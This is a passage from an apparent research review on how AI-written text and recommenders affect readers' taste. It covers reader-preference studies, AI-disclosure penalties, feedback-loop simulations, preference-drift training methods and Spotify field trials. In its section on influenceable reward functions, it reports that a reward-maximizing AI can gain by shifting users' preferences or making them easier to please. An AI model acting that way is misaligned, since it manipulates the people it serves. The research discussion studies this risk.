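The study reports its results as odds ratios. If readers choose the AI excerpt with probability p, the odds of choosing it are p / (1 − p), and the odds of choosing the human one are (1 − p) / p. Dividing the first by the second gives

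odds ratio = (p / (1 − p))²

A ratio of 1 means no preference, and a ratio above 1 favors AI. Working backward from the ratios gives the approximate share of choices that went to AI:

| Readers and type of AI text | Writing quality: odds ratio | Chose AI | Match to the author's style: odds ratio | Chose AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, prompted AI | 0.13 | 27% | 0.16 | 29% |
| General readers, prompted AI | 1.82 | 57% | 1.06 | 51% |
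| Experts, fine-tuned AI | 1.87 | 58% | 8.16 | 74% |
| General readers, fine-tuned AI | 5.42 | 70% | 16.65 | 80% |

Because they are squared, the ratios overstate how lopsided the choices were. The paper describes the experts' first two ratios as six- to eightfold preferences for human writing, but a split of 73% to 27% is less than three to one.

The experts and the general readers still disagreed about prompted AI text, so training on general readers' votes would move a model toward prose that experts reject. The general readers also disagreed with one another. Their chance-corrected agreement on quality was 0.08, compared with 0.41 for the experts, so their 57% is a slight lean among people with very different tastes. The instructions may have contributed to this lean by telling readers to consider coherence and fluency, which are strengths of chatbot prose.

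Fine-tuning narrowly reversed the experts' judgment of quality, with a margin of error from about 52% to 63%. The second test covered fewer authors and used only one AI excerpt for each. GPT-4o also corrected the fine-tuned excerpts for grammar and awkward phrasing before anyone judged them.

### How much stock phrases explain

Fine-tuning also made the text much harder to identify as AI-written. Pangram, an AI-text detector, flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Among the prompted excerpts, experts were less likely to choose those with high detection scores. General readers' choices were much less strongly related to the scores.

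Chakrabarty and colleagues examined why experts tended to reject writing with high AI-detection scores. They used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the link between two things is explained by a third. The density of clichés accounted for 16.4% of the link between detection scores and rejection, and three features of style together accounted for 25.4%. After fine-tuning, both figures were close to zero.

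The paper concludes that fine-tuning made the experts like the writing more by removing quirks such as clichés. That is probably part of the reason, but about three-quarters of the link remains unexplained. The analysis is also correlational, and excerpts with more clichés may have had other faults. A better test would be to edit only the clichés out of the prompted excerpts and show the new versions to other experts.

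It's also unclear whether recognizing AI writing affected the readers' judgments. They rated quality and style but weren't asked to guess who wrote each text. An expert who rejects a cliché may suspect a chatbot wrote it, or may dislike clichés no matter who writes them.

### When identical text carries an AI label

Experiments with labels isolate the second step, from suspicion to lower enjoyment. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2026) reports 16 experiments with 27,491 people. Before participants read a poem or story, the researchers told them, at random, that either an AI or a person had written it. The text was the same in both cases, so its style can't explain any difference in the ratings.

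Labeling creative writing as AI-generated lowered readers' ratings by an average of 6.2%, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. In one experiment with third-person stories, average enjoyment was 5.01 out of 7 when the stories were labeled as human-written and 4.77 when they were labeled as AI-generated.

Most of the texts came from ChatGPT, but one experiment in the paper's *Online Appendix* used prize-winning stories from 2018 to 2022, which people had presumably written without AI. Labeling the stories as AI work lowered their appeal by 0.39 points, and so did saying that a person had written them with AI. Giving the AI a name, a gender and a picture made the penalty larger in one experiment, but two follow-ups didn't confirm the result.

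Raj and colleagues attribute the penalty to authenticity, because people rated supposed AI work as less authentic and the penalty disappeared in analyses that controlled for those ratings. This is another mediation analysis with a similar weakness, since people who enjoy a story may also be more willing to call it authentic.

People may rate writing lower when they're told it's by AI and still be just as willing to read it. In an experiment by Martin Abel of Bowdoin College, 654 people read part of a story labeled as written by a human or by AI. Those who saw the AI label rated the story lower, but they spent as long reading it and would pay or work as much to finish it. This was true even of the 36% who said they valued human writing more. Some of the lower ratings may reflect disapproval of AI more than a lack of interest in the story.

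Labelers who compare two chatbot answers usually know that both came from AI, so the penalty doesn't affect which one they choose if it lowers both equally. But a user may send the chosen text to someone else, who has to guess where it came from. The first reader's preference doesn't measure how much the recognizable style will lower the second reader's opinion of the text.

Raj and colleagues found a penalty throughout the 16 experiments, which ran from March 2023 to June 2024. But they changed the texts, questions and AI models during that period, so the results can't show whether the penalty was growing or shrinking, and they aren't direct evidence about readers in 2026.

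### Whether people think a human made what they love

Outside experiments, people often have to guess who made something. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reanalyzed two earlier tests of such guesses. In the first, a 2024 online quiz, 11,123 blog readers judged whether each of 50 pictures came from a person or an AI, then named their favorite. The typical participant got 60% right, although the organizer had removed AI pictures with obvious defects.

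Participants thought a human had made their favorite picture 76.6% of the time, while other people thought so of the same pictures 54.6% of the time. After adjusting for how often each person answered "human" and how human each picture looked to everyone, the difference was 22.1 percentage points. It was almost the same for favorites made by AI (21.8 points) and by humans (22.4), so it didn't come from people correctly recognizing good human art.

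Disliking AI art did little to stop people from preferring it. Among those with the lowest opinion of it, 47% chose an AI picture as their favorite, and 80% of those who did believed a person had made it.

#### Which comes first

People may enjoy a picture more because they think a human made it, or they may conclude that a human made it because they enjoy it. The quiz can't separate these explanations, partly because people named their favorite after making all their guesses.

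The second test, a study of poetry, reversed the order by having 230 people rate each of ten poems before guessing who wrote it. For each extra point out of 7 they gave a poem for quality, they were 11.5 percentage points more likely to guess that a human wrote it. But they rated the AI poems higher on average, at 5.30 against 4.18 for the human poems, so a high rating was actually a sign of AI.

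Readers who rate a poem before guessing its origin may already suspect a chatbot from the opening line, so the order of the questions doesn't prove that their liking came first. Chen and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which 65 people rated images either before or after guessing their origin, and the order made no difference.

In the poetry study, readers rated poems they believed to be human 0.89 points higher than poems they believed to be AI. Other participants, whom the researchers told who had written the poems, gave ratings 0.81 points higher when the label named a known poet instead of an AI program. These differences are close enough that belief alone could explain nearly the whole first gap, though the poet's fame probably increased the second. In two experiments where Raj and colleagues used poems and named no poet, the human label raised quality ratings by only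 about 0.2 to 0.3 points.

This suggests that belief affects liking, but not enough to explain the whole gap, so liking may also affect the guess. The comparison is rough, because the poems differed and people may trust their own guesses more than a researcher's label. Something else could also raise both judgments, such as a sense that the artist intended every detail. Chen and colleagues say their data can't settle the question. They propose changing how much people enjoy a work without changing the work, then measuring whether people's guesses change too.

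If people's liking for a work does affect whether they guess that AI made it, the best unlabeled AI work may escape the penalty, while a mediocre human story may be faulted for sounding like a chatbot. But the pictures date from 2024 and the AI poems came from ChatGPT 3.5, so the reanalysis can't show how well people recognize AI style now.

### Five years of interviews with painters

In *Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2025) followed a group of Chinese digital painters, initially 17, from 2021 to 2025, surveying and interviewing them every year. Unlike the experiments above, this design can show how individuals change.

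The painters rated their overall attitude to using AI in creative work from 0 to 10:

| Year | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attitude | 2.18 | 1.20 | 5.07 | 8.07 | 7.57 |

In 2022, many painters called AI pictures ugly or worthless. As the generators improved, painters began to save AI pictures for their color schemes and use AI for rough sketches. By 2025, six of them described aesthetic fatigue. One found the pictures "too perfect in a way that feels unsettling," and another said that after a while the pictures all started to look the same.

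Polish seems to have turned from a strength into a warning sign for these painters, but their interviews can't separate the effect of recognizing AI style from money worries or from having seen too many similar pictures. One painter had already complained in 2022 that AI pictures all looked the same. By 2025, the painters also had other reasons to resent AI, since five reported lower pay, fewer jobs or unemployment.

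Their attitude toward using AI stayed positive in 2025 despite the fatigue. The survey asked about AI as a working tool, and a painter can find AI useful while enjoying its pictures less.

The study is small, and its records aren't entirely consistent. Meng and colleagues say that 13 painters took part in the last two years, but the averages they report for those years are possible only with 14. They also quote a 2025 interview with a painter whom they list as having left after 2022.

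### Words that spread with chatbots and then declined

In *Human-LLM Coevolution*, Geng and Trotta (2025) counted how often words appeared each month in the abstracts of research papers. Several well-known words associated with chatbots became less common from April 2024, soon after researchers had drawn attention to them. Geng and Trotta think the decline began because writers were avoiding these words, since a switch to newer models would have caused it later.

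*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) analyzes papers from a large conference on human–computer interaction and reaches a different conclusion. Of 17 words typical of AI, 11 had more than doubled in frequency by 2024, and many later became less common. The study attributes the decline more to changes in the models than to writers avoiding the words.

The evidence fits a mixture of both explanations. The timing of the 2024 decline favors avoidance, but newer models also have different habits. According to *Beyond Via* (2026), models such as GPT-5 tend to put "via" and "beyond" in paper titles, and both words became unusually common in real titles from 2025. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026), which covers 1.8 million articles, found that AI-associated words peaked in June 2025 at 58.4 per 10,000 words and fell to 51.5 by December. Its data couldn't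 show whether the tools or the writers had changed. The two causes may also be connected, since developers could have trained models to avoid words that users had started to mock.

The words best known as signs of AI writing aren't always the most overused. In the engineering articles, "underscore" appeared 24 times as often as earlier trends predicted, while the better-known "delve" remained rare. *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025) also found that "underscore" had spread most widely in full papers. It suggests that writers may be more likely to replace "delve" and "showcase" because they sound less academic.

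Writers can drop a few famous words and still keep the wider style. The conference papers became harder to read between 2025 and 2026, and scores on a standard readability scale fell more in that year than in the whole period from 1982 to 2020. Chatbots may not be the only cause, because writers began moving toward longer words before chatbots were available.

These counts are good evidence that writing has changed, but weak evidence about taste. A researcher may delete "delve" to avoid being accused of using AI, even if neither the researcher nor the readers mind the word.

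### Trying to sound unlike a model

The master's thesis *Machine Speech, Human Speech* (Mezeklieva, 2026) describes an experiment in which people deliberately avoided AI style. A chain of people edited a news article to make it sound more human, each starting from the previous person's version. Each editor had to make the text unlike the output of a simulated AI model that had already adopted the earlier editors' changes.

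In every chain, editors were still finding changes they believed in when the experiment ended. But the editors themselves judged whether their changes had helped, and other readers might not have noticed any difference.

The vocabulary became less varied with each editor, although people who want to stand out from another group often invent new expressions. This may be partly because varied vocabulary has become a sign of AI. In the conference papers, a measure of vocabulary variety rose by 18.9% between 2021–2023 and 2024–2026. Plain, repetitive wording could therefore be an easy way to sound human.

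The experiment shows change from one editor to the next, not over years. Real writers don't take turns editing one article, and many never try to sound unlike a chatbot. Mezeklieva notes that some chatbot words have even spread into unscripted speech, so some people may adopt the style through exposure while others avoid it because of its reputation. Future models will learn from both groups. If they also learn the plainer wording, it will no longer be a sign of human authorship, and writers who want to sound human will have to find another one.

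## Models and simulations of systems that shape the taste they learn from

People will read and react to whatever style future AI systems adopt, then supply the next round of training data. Few experiments last long enough to follow many such rounds, so researchers model the process instead. A very small model of it needs only one reader and two styles.

### A feedback loop with two styles

Suppose a reader picks style A over style B with probability p. The system always shows the style the reader is likelier to pick, and each showing closes 2% of the remaining distance to certainty, which is a crude version of the mere exposure effect. When the system shows A,

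new p = p + 0.02 × (1 − p)

When it shows B, p falls by 2% of its value. After 50 showings, p's remaining distance from 0 or 1 is 0.98^50, or about 36%, of what it was. A reader who began at 0.55 is now at about 0.84, while a reader who began at 0.45 has seen B every time and is at about 0.16.

The system's accuracy, meaning the chance that the reader would pick the style it shows, has risen from 55% to 84%. The readers changed to fit the system's prediction, which stayed the same throughout, so the rise doesn't show that the system got better at predicting. Even a wrong prediction can come true this way. If a reader begins at 0.52 and the system mistakenly shows B 50 times, the reader ends up picking B 81% of the time.

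Experiments have found that exposure can also lower liking. A simple satiation rule models this by cutting a reader's liking for a style by 2% each time the system shows it. The first reader's p falls from 0.55 to 0.497 after five showings, which makes B the favorite. One showing of B makes A the favorite again, and from then on the system has to switch styles after every showing. Although it always makes the best choice available, its accuracy stays just above 50%.

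So accuracy is a poor measure of how well a system has learned people's taste. The exposure rule raises accuracy even though the system learns nothing, and the satiation rule lowers it without any mistake by the system.

### When interest runs to extremes

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, studied the conditions under which such loops never settle. In their simulation, a user has an interest score μ for each item and clicks on it with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−μ)). A click changes the score by a fixed step, and showing the item without a click changes it by the same step in the other direction. The researchers call the process degenerate if interest can move arbitrarily far from where it started.

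They proved that this happens under fairly mild conditions if the recommender keeps showing an item forever. The strongest version holds if steps are limited in size, high interest tends to grow and low interest tends to shrink. The recommender can then control only how fast interest moves, unless it stops showing the item.

The simulation had 100 items and showed the user five at each of 5,000 steps. The user's interests became extreme fastest with a recommender that knew them perfectly, more slowly with two standard algorithms that had to learn from clicks, and slowest when items were chosen at random. The best remedies were to keep exploring at random and to keep adding new items. A language model can write any number of new jokes, but if readers respond mainly to the format, few of those jokes may count as new items.

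The interest scores have no upper limit, which makes some of the drift less meaningful. A user with a score of 5 already clicks 99% of the time, so a rise from 5 to 50 hardly changes what the user does.

The simulation also includes satiation, apparently by accident. The researchers drew each item's step at random between −0.01 and 0.01, so for about half the items a click lowers interest. The rule pulls interest in these items back toward neutral, although the paper says that interest in every item runs to an extreme. A recommender that favors whatever the user currently likes will tend to drop these items and keep the ones that users never tire of. If real people eventually tire of nearly everything, the simulation overstates how far their interests will narrow.

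### How choices converge when tastes stay fixed

People's choices can become more alike even if nobody's taste changes. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulated 100 users with fixed tastes. Ten new items arrived at each step, and every user picked one item they had not picked before. Users could judge almost exactly how much they would enjoy each item, but they favored items near the top of the list they were shown. The model multiplied an item's appeal by its rank to the power −0.8, so a user would pick the tenth item over the first only if it was more than six times as appealing.

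To measure similarity, the researchers paired each user with the most similar other user and divided the number of items both had chosen by the number that either had chosen. Two users with ten items each, five of them shared, would score 5/15, or 0.33. The researchers then compared this overlap with the overlap the same users would have had under a perfect recommender.

When a recommender trained only once, the overlap rose slightly and then returned to the ideal level. When it retrained at every step on choices it had influenced, the overlap rose above that level and kept growing, with no matching gain in enjoyment. This happened with all four realistic recommendation methods. Users who got less enjoyment than under the perfect recommender also tended to overlap more with their nearest neighbor.

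People can choose only from what a system shows them, so evidence that real users choose increasingly similar things doesn't prove that their tastes have converged. Preference pairs have the same limitation. If a model writes mostly metaphors about rivers, the winning metaphor will usually be about a river.

Chaney and colleagues suggest weighting users' choices to correct for what the system had shown them. In a preliminary test, this raised enjoyment and reduced the overlap. They also advise platforms to record information about the recommendation system along with users' choices. For an image generator, that would mean storing every picture a user saw, including the ones they didn't pick.

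### Individual and collective diversity

A recommender can make each person's choices more varied while making the whole group's choices less varied. Suppose four readers each read a different genre, either horror, romance, satire or haiku. A recommender then leads all four to split their reading between romance and satire. Each reader now reads two genres instead of one, but the group reads two instead of four.

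In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in simulated shopping. They started with the Amazon purchase histories of 2,191 people and simulated two more years of purchases. Each simulated shopper took one of 20 recommended products with a fixed probability, called the adoption rate, and otherwise chose independently.

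The researchers measured diversity with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when purchases are spread evenly across products and approaches 1 when nearly all of them go to a few. As adoption rose from 0% to 100%, the average shopper's purchases became more even, with the coefficient falling by 11% to 35% depending on the recommender. But most recommenders concentrated the group's purchases on fewer products. The overlap between shoppers' purchases more than doubled with one recommender and fell by a third with another.

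A follow-up, *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026), added listening histories from the music service Last.fm and tracked monthly changes. After two simulated years, individual consumption was again generally more even at higher adoption rates, especially in music. But within each run, it became less even over time, whatever the adoption rate. The researchers conclude that the gain in individual diversity is illusory because the feedback loop gradually narrows what each person consumes. For the group as a whole, one recommender raised the Amazon coefficient from 0.71 to 0.95, while the changes on Last.fm were small.

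That conclusion goes too far, because the same narrowing occurred when simulated users followed no recommendations. A more likely cause is how they choose on their own. Of the items they consider, 40% are the most popular overall and another 40% are the ones they have already chosen most often.

The measure of individual diversity is also misleading. It covers only the items a person has consumed, so someone who buys only coffee, ten times, scores 0, the same as someone who buys ten different things once each. Barlacchi and colleagues themselves note that one recommender's apparent gain in musical diversity came from people dividing their listening differently among music they already knew. Counting the new artists each person tried would be more informative.

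None of these simulations includes a system that creates new items. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes users, recommenders and creators as three parts of one system, in which creators move toward the formats that get the most engagement. A chatbot both creates and selects items, so its training could reduce the variety available more directly than a recommender does.

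### Rewards that change and can be influenced

A simulation can show that a system changes people's taste, but whether the change is good depends on which version of their taste should count. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, developed a framework for this problem. Standard reinforcement learning has states of the world, actions that change them and one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state, θ, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, and the AI's actions can move a person from one θ to another. The total reward is

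sum over all steps t of R_θ(what happens at step t)

and a developer has to decide which θ to use at each step.

Suppose a reader likes dry jokes and dislikes puns, but a day of puns is enough to reverse this, and a day of dry jokes reverses it back. Count a day of dry jokes as 0 under either taste. A day of puns is worth −10 under the dry taste and +10 under the pun taste. A chatbot that tells only dry jokes always scores 0 in total. One that tells only puns scores:

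| Taste used to judge the jokes | 1 day | 2 days | 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial taste | −10 | −20 | −300 |
| Taste of the moment | −10 | 0 | +280 |
| Final taste | +10 | +20 | +300 |

The chatbot should never tell a pun if we judge by the reader's initial taste, but it should start immediately if we judge by their final taste. If we judge by the reader's taste at each moment, puns are worthwhile only if the reader will use the chatbot for at least three days.

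The example has the same structure as one in the paper, in which a recommender can turn a man named Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Most people would want to protect Bob's initial preferences. But if the example used difficult poems instead of puns, and a reader disliked them at first and later loved them, most people would probably approve of the change. The numbers could be identical in both cases, which is why Carroll and colleagues argue that we sometimes can't decide from the mathematics alone which taste should count. This matters especially in art, where people often value having acquired a taste.

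According to Carroll and colleagues, existing training methods implicitly choose which taste to optimize for. Recommenders trained on clicks use the taste of the moment. Standard RLHF is closer to using the final taste, because raters judge a response after reading it, when it may already have influenced them. Developers who fit a reward model once and then use it to train a chatbot for long conversations are using the initial taste.

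#### Eight notions of alignment

The paper compares eight ways to decide which taste should count. The last column of the table below applies each one to the pun example, assuming the reader would keep the dry taste without the chatbot.

| Notion | Taste used to judge the result | Main cost | Best jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The taste at each moment | Can reward making people easier to please | Puns, if use lasts at least three days |
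| Final reward | The taste at the end | Ignores all earlier objections | Puns |
| Initial reward | The taste at the start | Can lock in a taste or leave people unhappy later | Dry jokes |
| Natural shifts | The tastes a person would have had without the AI | Gives up on the AI helping someone's taste improve | Dry jokes |
| Constrained real-time | The taste at each moment, with no influence allowed | May leave the AI little to do | Dry jokes |
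| Myopic | The current taste, looking one step ahead | Misses long-term harm | Dry jokes |
| Privileged reward | One taste that the developer considers correct | Requires someone to choose it | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | Every taste the person could come to have | Often allows only inaction | Dry jokes |

ParetoUD allows the AI to influence someone only if, under every taste they could come to have, they would rate the result at least as highly as having no AI. It would rule out the puns, but also the difficult poems.

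Optimizing for people's initial tastes can still reward influencing them. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike the life. An assistant that maximized his initial preferences would encourage him to become a poet and keep him working as one after he had come to hate it.

Changing how far ahead the system plans doesn't solve the problem either. A system that plans only one day ahead gains nothing from converting the reader to puns. But clickbait works immediately and loses people's trust later, so a system needs a longer horizon to detect the harm. Carroll and colleagues also study a simple case with two tastes, where the change from one to the other can't be undone. They prove that a system that maximizes real-time reward over a long enough period will always change the person's taste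 if the new taste allows a higher average reward in the long run than the old one. A chatbot trained to maximize long-term enjoyment could therefore do better by making its readers easier to please than by writing better jokes.

These small examples prove that each notion can fail, but they don't show how often it would. For jokes, where a mistake does little harm, an imperfect notion may be good enough. A bigger practical problem is that three of the notions depend on what would happen if the AI did nothing. A chatbot asked for a joke has to use some style, and its readers may see plenty of other AI writing anyway. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that inaction can be hard to define.

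### Training methods that track drift

Other researchers look for ways to keep a model up to date, leaving aside which taste should count. Standard training counts old and new votes equally. Since old votes usually outnumber new ones, the model mostly learns the old preference.

*Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024) adapts DPO so that older preference pairs count for less. For example, if a vote loses 10% of its weight every month, a year-old vote counts 28% as much as a new one, and all past votes together count as much as ten months of new ones. If taste hasn't changed, this weighting loses some useful information.

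The tests covered sudden and gradual preference shifts of different strengths. The method clearly beat standard DPO when preferences shifted strongly, and matched it when they hardly changed. A version that used only recent data also beat standard DPO when preferences drifted. The method therefore seems a fairly safe default, although developers still have to choose how quickly to discount old votes.

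#### Selective forgetting and exploration

Discounting by age weakens everything the model has learned, including the parts that are still correct. A reader who gets tired of puns probably still cares about grammar. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026), in *PEARL*, propose forgetting only what seems to have changed. Their system leaves the language model alone and trains a small separate model to choose among several candidate responses. It picks the one with the highest value of

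predicted rating + γ × recent error for this user × uncertainty about this response

Here γ sets how much the system explores overall. If its recent predictions for a user have been accurate, it mostly picks the response with the highest predicted rating. After a bad prediction, it is more likely to try responses whose predicted ratings are uncertain. Each update sets the recent error to 30% of its old value plus 70% of the latest mistake, so a mistake of 0.4 raises a recent error of 0.05 to about 0.3. This makes the exploration bonus about six times as large after a single response.

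PEARL forgets through its uncertainty term. Normally, uncertainty about a kind of response only shrinks as ratings accumulate. PEARL raises it again when a prediction is worse than usual for that user, but only for responses with similar features. An unexpectedly low rating for a pun would make the system less sure about puns but not about grammar.

Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy tested the method on PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people rated responses from 21 language models. They simulated drift by reversing all the ratings of some users after the initial training, so that each user's favorite response became their least favorite. These were the average ratings of the chosen responses, on a scale from 0 to 1:

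| Users with reversed ratings | PEARL | Updated, no exploration | Never updated | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.651 | 0.631 | 0.604 | 0.548 |
| 50% | 0.641 | 0.601 | 0.541 | 0.542 |
| 75% | 0.667 | 0.621 | 0.480 | 0.537 |

When most users' preferences had reversed, a model that never updated did worse than random choice. With half of the users reversed, ordinary updating scored 0.06 higher than never updating. Exploration added another 0.015, and selective forgetting a further 0.025. When nobody's ratings changed, PEARL scored 0.681, only 0.003 below the 0.684 of the updated model without exploration.

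The test doesn't match the problem that motivated the method, though. PEARL is for people who change some preferences and keep others, but the researchers reversed all of the affected users' preferences. Their results show that the system recovers from a complete reversal, but not whether it can tell a dislike of puns from a dislike of bad grammar. They also kept only 5,011 interactions and ran 36,560 rounds of selection, so the same recorded responses came up many times. Each response kept the same rating every time, whereas a real person might have tired of it.

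#### Why tracking drift can make the loop worse

In both studies, the researchers imposed the change in preferences, so the system's choices had no effect on anyone's taste. The results show how well each method tracks changes in preferences, but not what happens when the system causes them.

In the two-style loop with the exposure rule, the reader's choices go from 55–45 to 84–16 because the system keeps showing A. If a developer discounts old votes, the nearly even early choices count for less and the lopsided recent ones dominate. Discounting works as intended, but it raises the system's confidence in a preference the system helped create.

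PEARL could add to the problem because it explores less when its predictions are accurate. Under the exposure rule, predictions become more accurate as the reader's taste narrows, so PEARL would explore less when the reader most needed to see something else. Jiang and colleagues' remedy of continuous random exploration avoids this, but it keeps making some recommendations worse even when the system's predictions are right.

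Under the satiation rule, the same methods help, because recent votes show that the reader no longer prefers A and older votes are out of date. A developer therefore needs to know why preferences changed to decide how much to trust the newest data. Carroll and colleagues warn that periodic retraining may not undo a locked-in taste, because people may report the preferences they now have. Old votes may be the only record of what people liked before they used the system, so a developer who trains on recent data should still keep the old votes.

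### Why personalization can strengthen the loop

Personalized reward models can serve tastes that an average misses, but they can also give each person a steadier stream of what that person already prefers. De Pasquale and colleagues describe this as a positive feedback loop that can narrow what people see. Under the exposure rule, 50 showings would have these effects on the two readers:

| What the system shows | Reader who began at 0.55 | Reader who began at 0.45 |
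|---|---|---|
| Each reader's likelier favorite | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| Style A to everyone | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| A or B at random | 0.52 on average | 0.48 on average |
| The favorite 80% of the time, otherwise the other style | 0.71 on average | 0.29 on average |

Personalization widens the difference between the readers from 10 points to 67. A single style for everyone nearly eliminates the difference but changes the second reader's taste even more than personalization does. So a system can shape taste even without personalization. A varied mix does much more to limit the effect, whether or not the system is personalized.

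Personalized systems also start with very little information about each new user. When people's tastes conflicted, the personalized image model PAMELA did little better than guessing for new users. At that accuracy, a system would start many people with the wrong style. Under the exposure rule, they could come to prefer that style, and the system would then have no errors to learn from.

Under the satiation rule, a personalized system would at least get evidence of its mistakes if users stayed long enough to correct them. De Pasquale and colleagues point out that when a system predicts a group's preferences poorly, that group gets less relevant recommendations and engages less. The group would then supply less of the data needed to improve those predictions.

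To measure its influence on users' taste, a company could show a small, randomly chosen group a random mix of styles for several months, then give all users the same blind comparisons. If users of the personalized version preferred style A 84% of the time and similar users in the random group preferred it 52% of the time, the 32-point difference would be the effect of personalization. The drawback is that some people in the random group would see more of what they don't like.

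## Field evidence from music services and deployed chatbots

Spotify has tested personalization by randomly assigning users to different recommendations. In *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020) report the results for 852,937 paying subscribers in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on the service.

### Personalized podcasts on Spotify

For two weeks in spring 2019, the app's home page showed each of these people a shelf of ten podcasts. For about half of them, a neural network picked the podcasts using their music history and demographic details. The other half saw the ten podcasts most popular with people of their gender, age group and country.

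Personalization increased podcast streams per person by 28.9%. The whole increase came from more people trying podcasts, since those who would have listened anyway played slightly fewer.

The researchers measured the diversity of each person's listening by its entropy:

entropy = −sum over categories of (share of listening × ln(share of listening))

Entropy is 0 for someone who listens to only one category, such as comedy, and about 0.69 for someone who splits their listening equally between two. Among people who played at least one podcast, entropy was 11.5% lower with personalization. Personalization also changed who played podcasts, so this comparison isn't fully randomized. But in a revised version of the paper, Holtz and colleagues estimate a drop of 11.3% for people who would have listened either way.

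The drop is small in practical terms. The published figures imply that average entropy fell from about 0.62 to 0.55, which is like going from 1.9 equally used categories to 1.7. Some of the drop may reflect how podcasts are tagged rather than what listeners wanted. Podcast makers choose the category tags, and the researchers divided each stream equally among a podcast's tags. Someone who plays one podcast with four tags therefore scores 1.39, twice as much as someone who plays two single-tag podcasts from different categories equally often. Holtz and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much of the drop came from people playing podcasts with fewer tags.

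Differences between listeners grew by 6% with personalized recommendations. The small two-style model also predicted an increase, but the comparison partly guarantees one, because listeners without personalized recommendations all saw the same popular podcasts if they were in the same demographic group.

People with personalized shelves also played 10.5% more podcasts from other parts of the app, and that listening was slightly less diverse too. Holtz and colleagues suggest that recommendations may therefore affect people's preferences. But those other parts include each user's library, which stores the podcasts they follow. Someone who follows a recommended podcast and later plays the next episode from their library hasn't necessarily changed their taste.

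#### What happened when the trial ended

The researchers tracked both groups until mid-July. The differences between them shrank quickly and in some cases disappeared. In the revised paper, Holtz and colleagues conclude that companies can "course correct" if personalization affects listening in ways they don't want.

That may be too optimistic, because Spotify gave the personalized shelf to all its users in late May. From then on, the two groups would have become more alike even if the trial had permanently changed the first group's taste. Only the first few weeks of the follow-up compare people who had seen personalized recommendations with people who hadn't.

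The fading also doesn't refute the simulations in which people's interests become extreme, because the trial had no feedback loop. Spotify chose the ten podcasts in advance, never updated them, and hid the shelf as soon as someone played or followed a podcast. In the simulations, the system keeps responding to people's choices for hundreds or thousands of steps.

The trial suggests that simulations should include forgetting. In the two-style example, each showing of style A closed 2% of the reader's remaining distance to always choosing A. Suppose the system shows A once a day, and the reader also drifts 5% of the way back to their original taste each day. A reader who began by choosing A 55% of the time would level off at about 68% instead of approaching 100%. If the system stopped showing A, the reader would lose half of that gain within two weeks. Whether a change is permanent depends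 heavily on how quickly people forget, which the simulations don't measure.

A two-week trial can miss changes that build up slowly. In the month-long chatbot trial by Kirk and colleagues, the gap in enjoyment between the warm and the distant versions was still closing at the end. The Spotify trial recorded what people played, not how much they enjoyed it. Its participants were also new to podcasts on the service, so people with established habits might respond differently.

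### Longer records of music listening

Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, used a much larger set of listening records, but without random assignment for the main comparisons. Their main dataset covers over 100 million users and about 70 billion streams from July 2019. They placed every song in a mathematical space where songs that often appear on the same playlists are close together, then gave each user a score:

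score = average similarity between each song played and the center of all the user's songs

A high score means narrow listening. Unlike entropy, this measure treats two Beatles songs as less diverse than a funk song and a Gregorian chant.

For almost all users, the music Spotify chose was narrower than the music they chose themselves. Users whose listening became broader over the following year tended to rely less on Spotify's choices. But people may use recommendations when they want similar music and find their own when they want something new, which would produce this pattern even if recommendations had no effect on taste. Anderson and colleagues say their data don't establish the cause. Their "algorithmic" category also includes playlists made by human editors.

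Listening diversity was fairly stable. Users' scores correlated at 0.72 from one month to the next and at 0.56 over a year. If the one-month correlation is below 1 mostly because of measurement noise, the underlying correlation over a year would be about 0.56 / 0.72, or 0.78. That suggests some real change but no general narrowing of taste. However, the score measures only how varied someone's music is, so a person who switched entirely from jazz to metal could keep the same score.

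People with broader listening were also up to 25 percentage points less likely to leave Spotify than narrow listeners who played a similar number of songs. A company that maximizes streams this week might therefore lose subscribers later. But enthusiastic music fans may both listen more widely and stay longer, so making someone's listening more varied wouldn't necessarily keep them subscribed.

Other field studies have found different effects on diversity. *Streaming Services and the Homogenization of Music Consumption* (2020) found that people listened to a wider range of music after joining Spotify. Joining also made their listening less alike, after adjusting for the chance overlap that wider listening creates, and this effect grew over time. *Follow the guides* (2021), a study of users' streaming histories, found that algorithmic and editorial recommendations can have opposite effects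 on diversity, depending on the type of user. Holtz and colleagues cite an experiment by Lee and Hosanagar in which recommendations left individual diversity unchanged or slightly higher but made purchases as a whole less diverse. These studies use different products, algorithms and measures, so none provides a general rule for how a chatbot would affect its users' taste.

### Popularity in parallel markets

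Platforms can also affect choices by showing people what others have picked. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) studied this in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* by building a music website with 48 songs by unknown bands. The 14,341 participants, mostly from a website for teenagers, could listen to, rate and download the songs.

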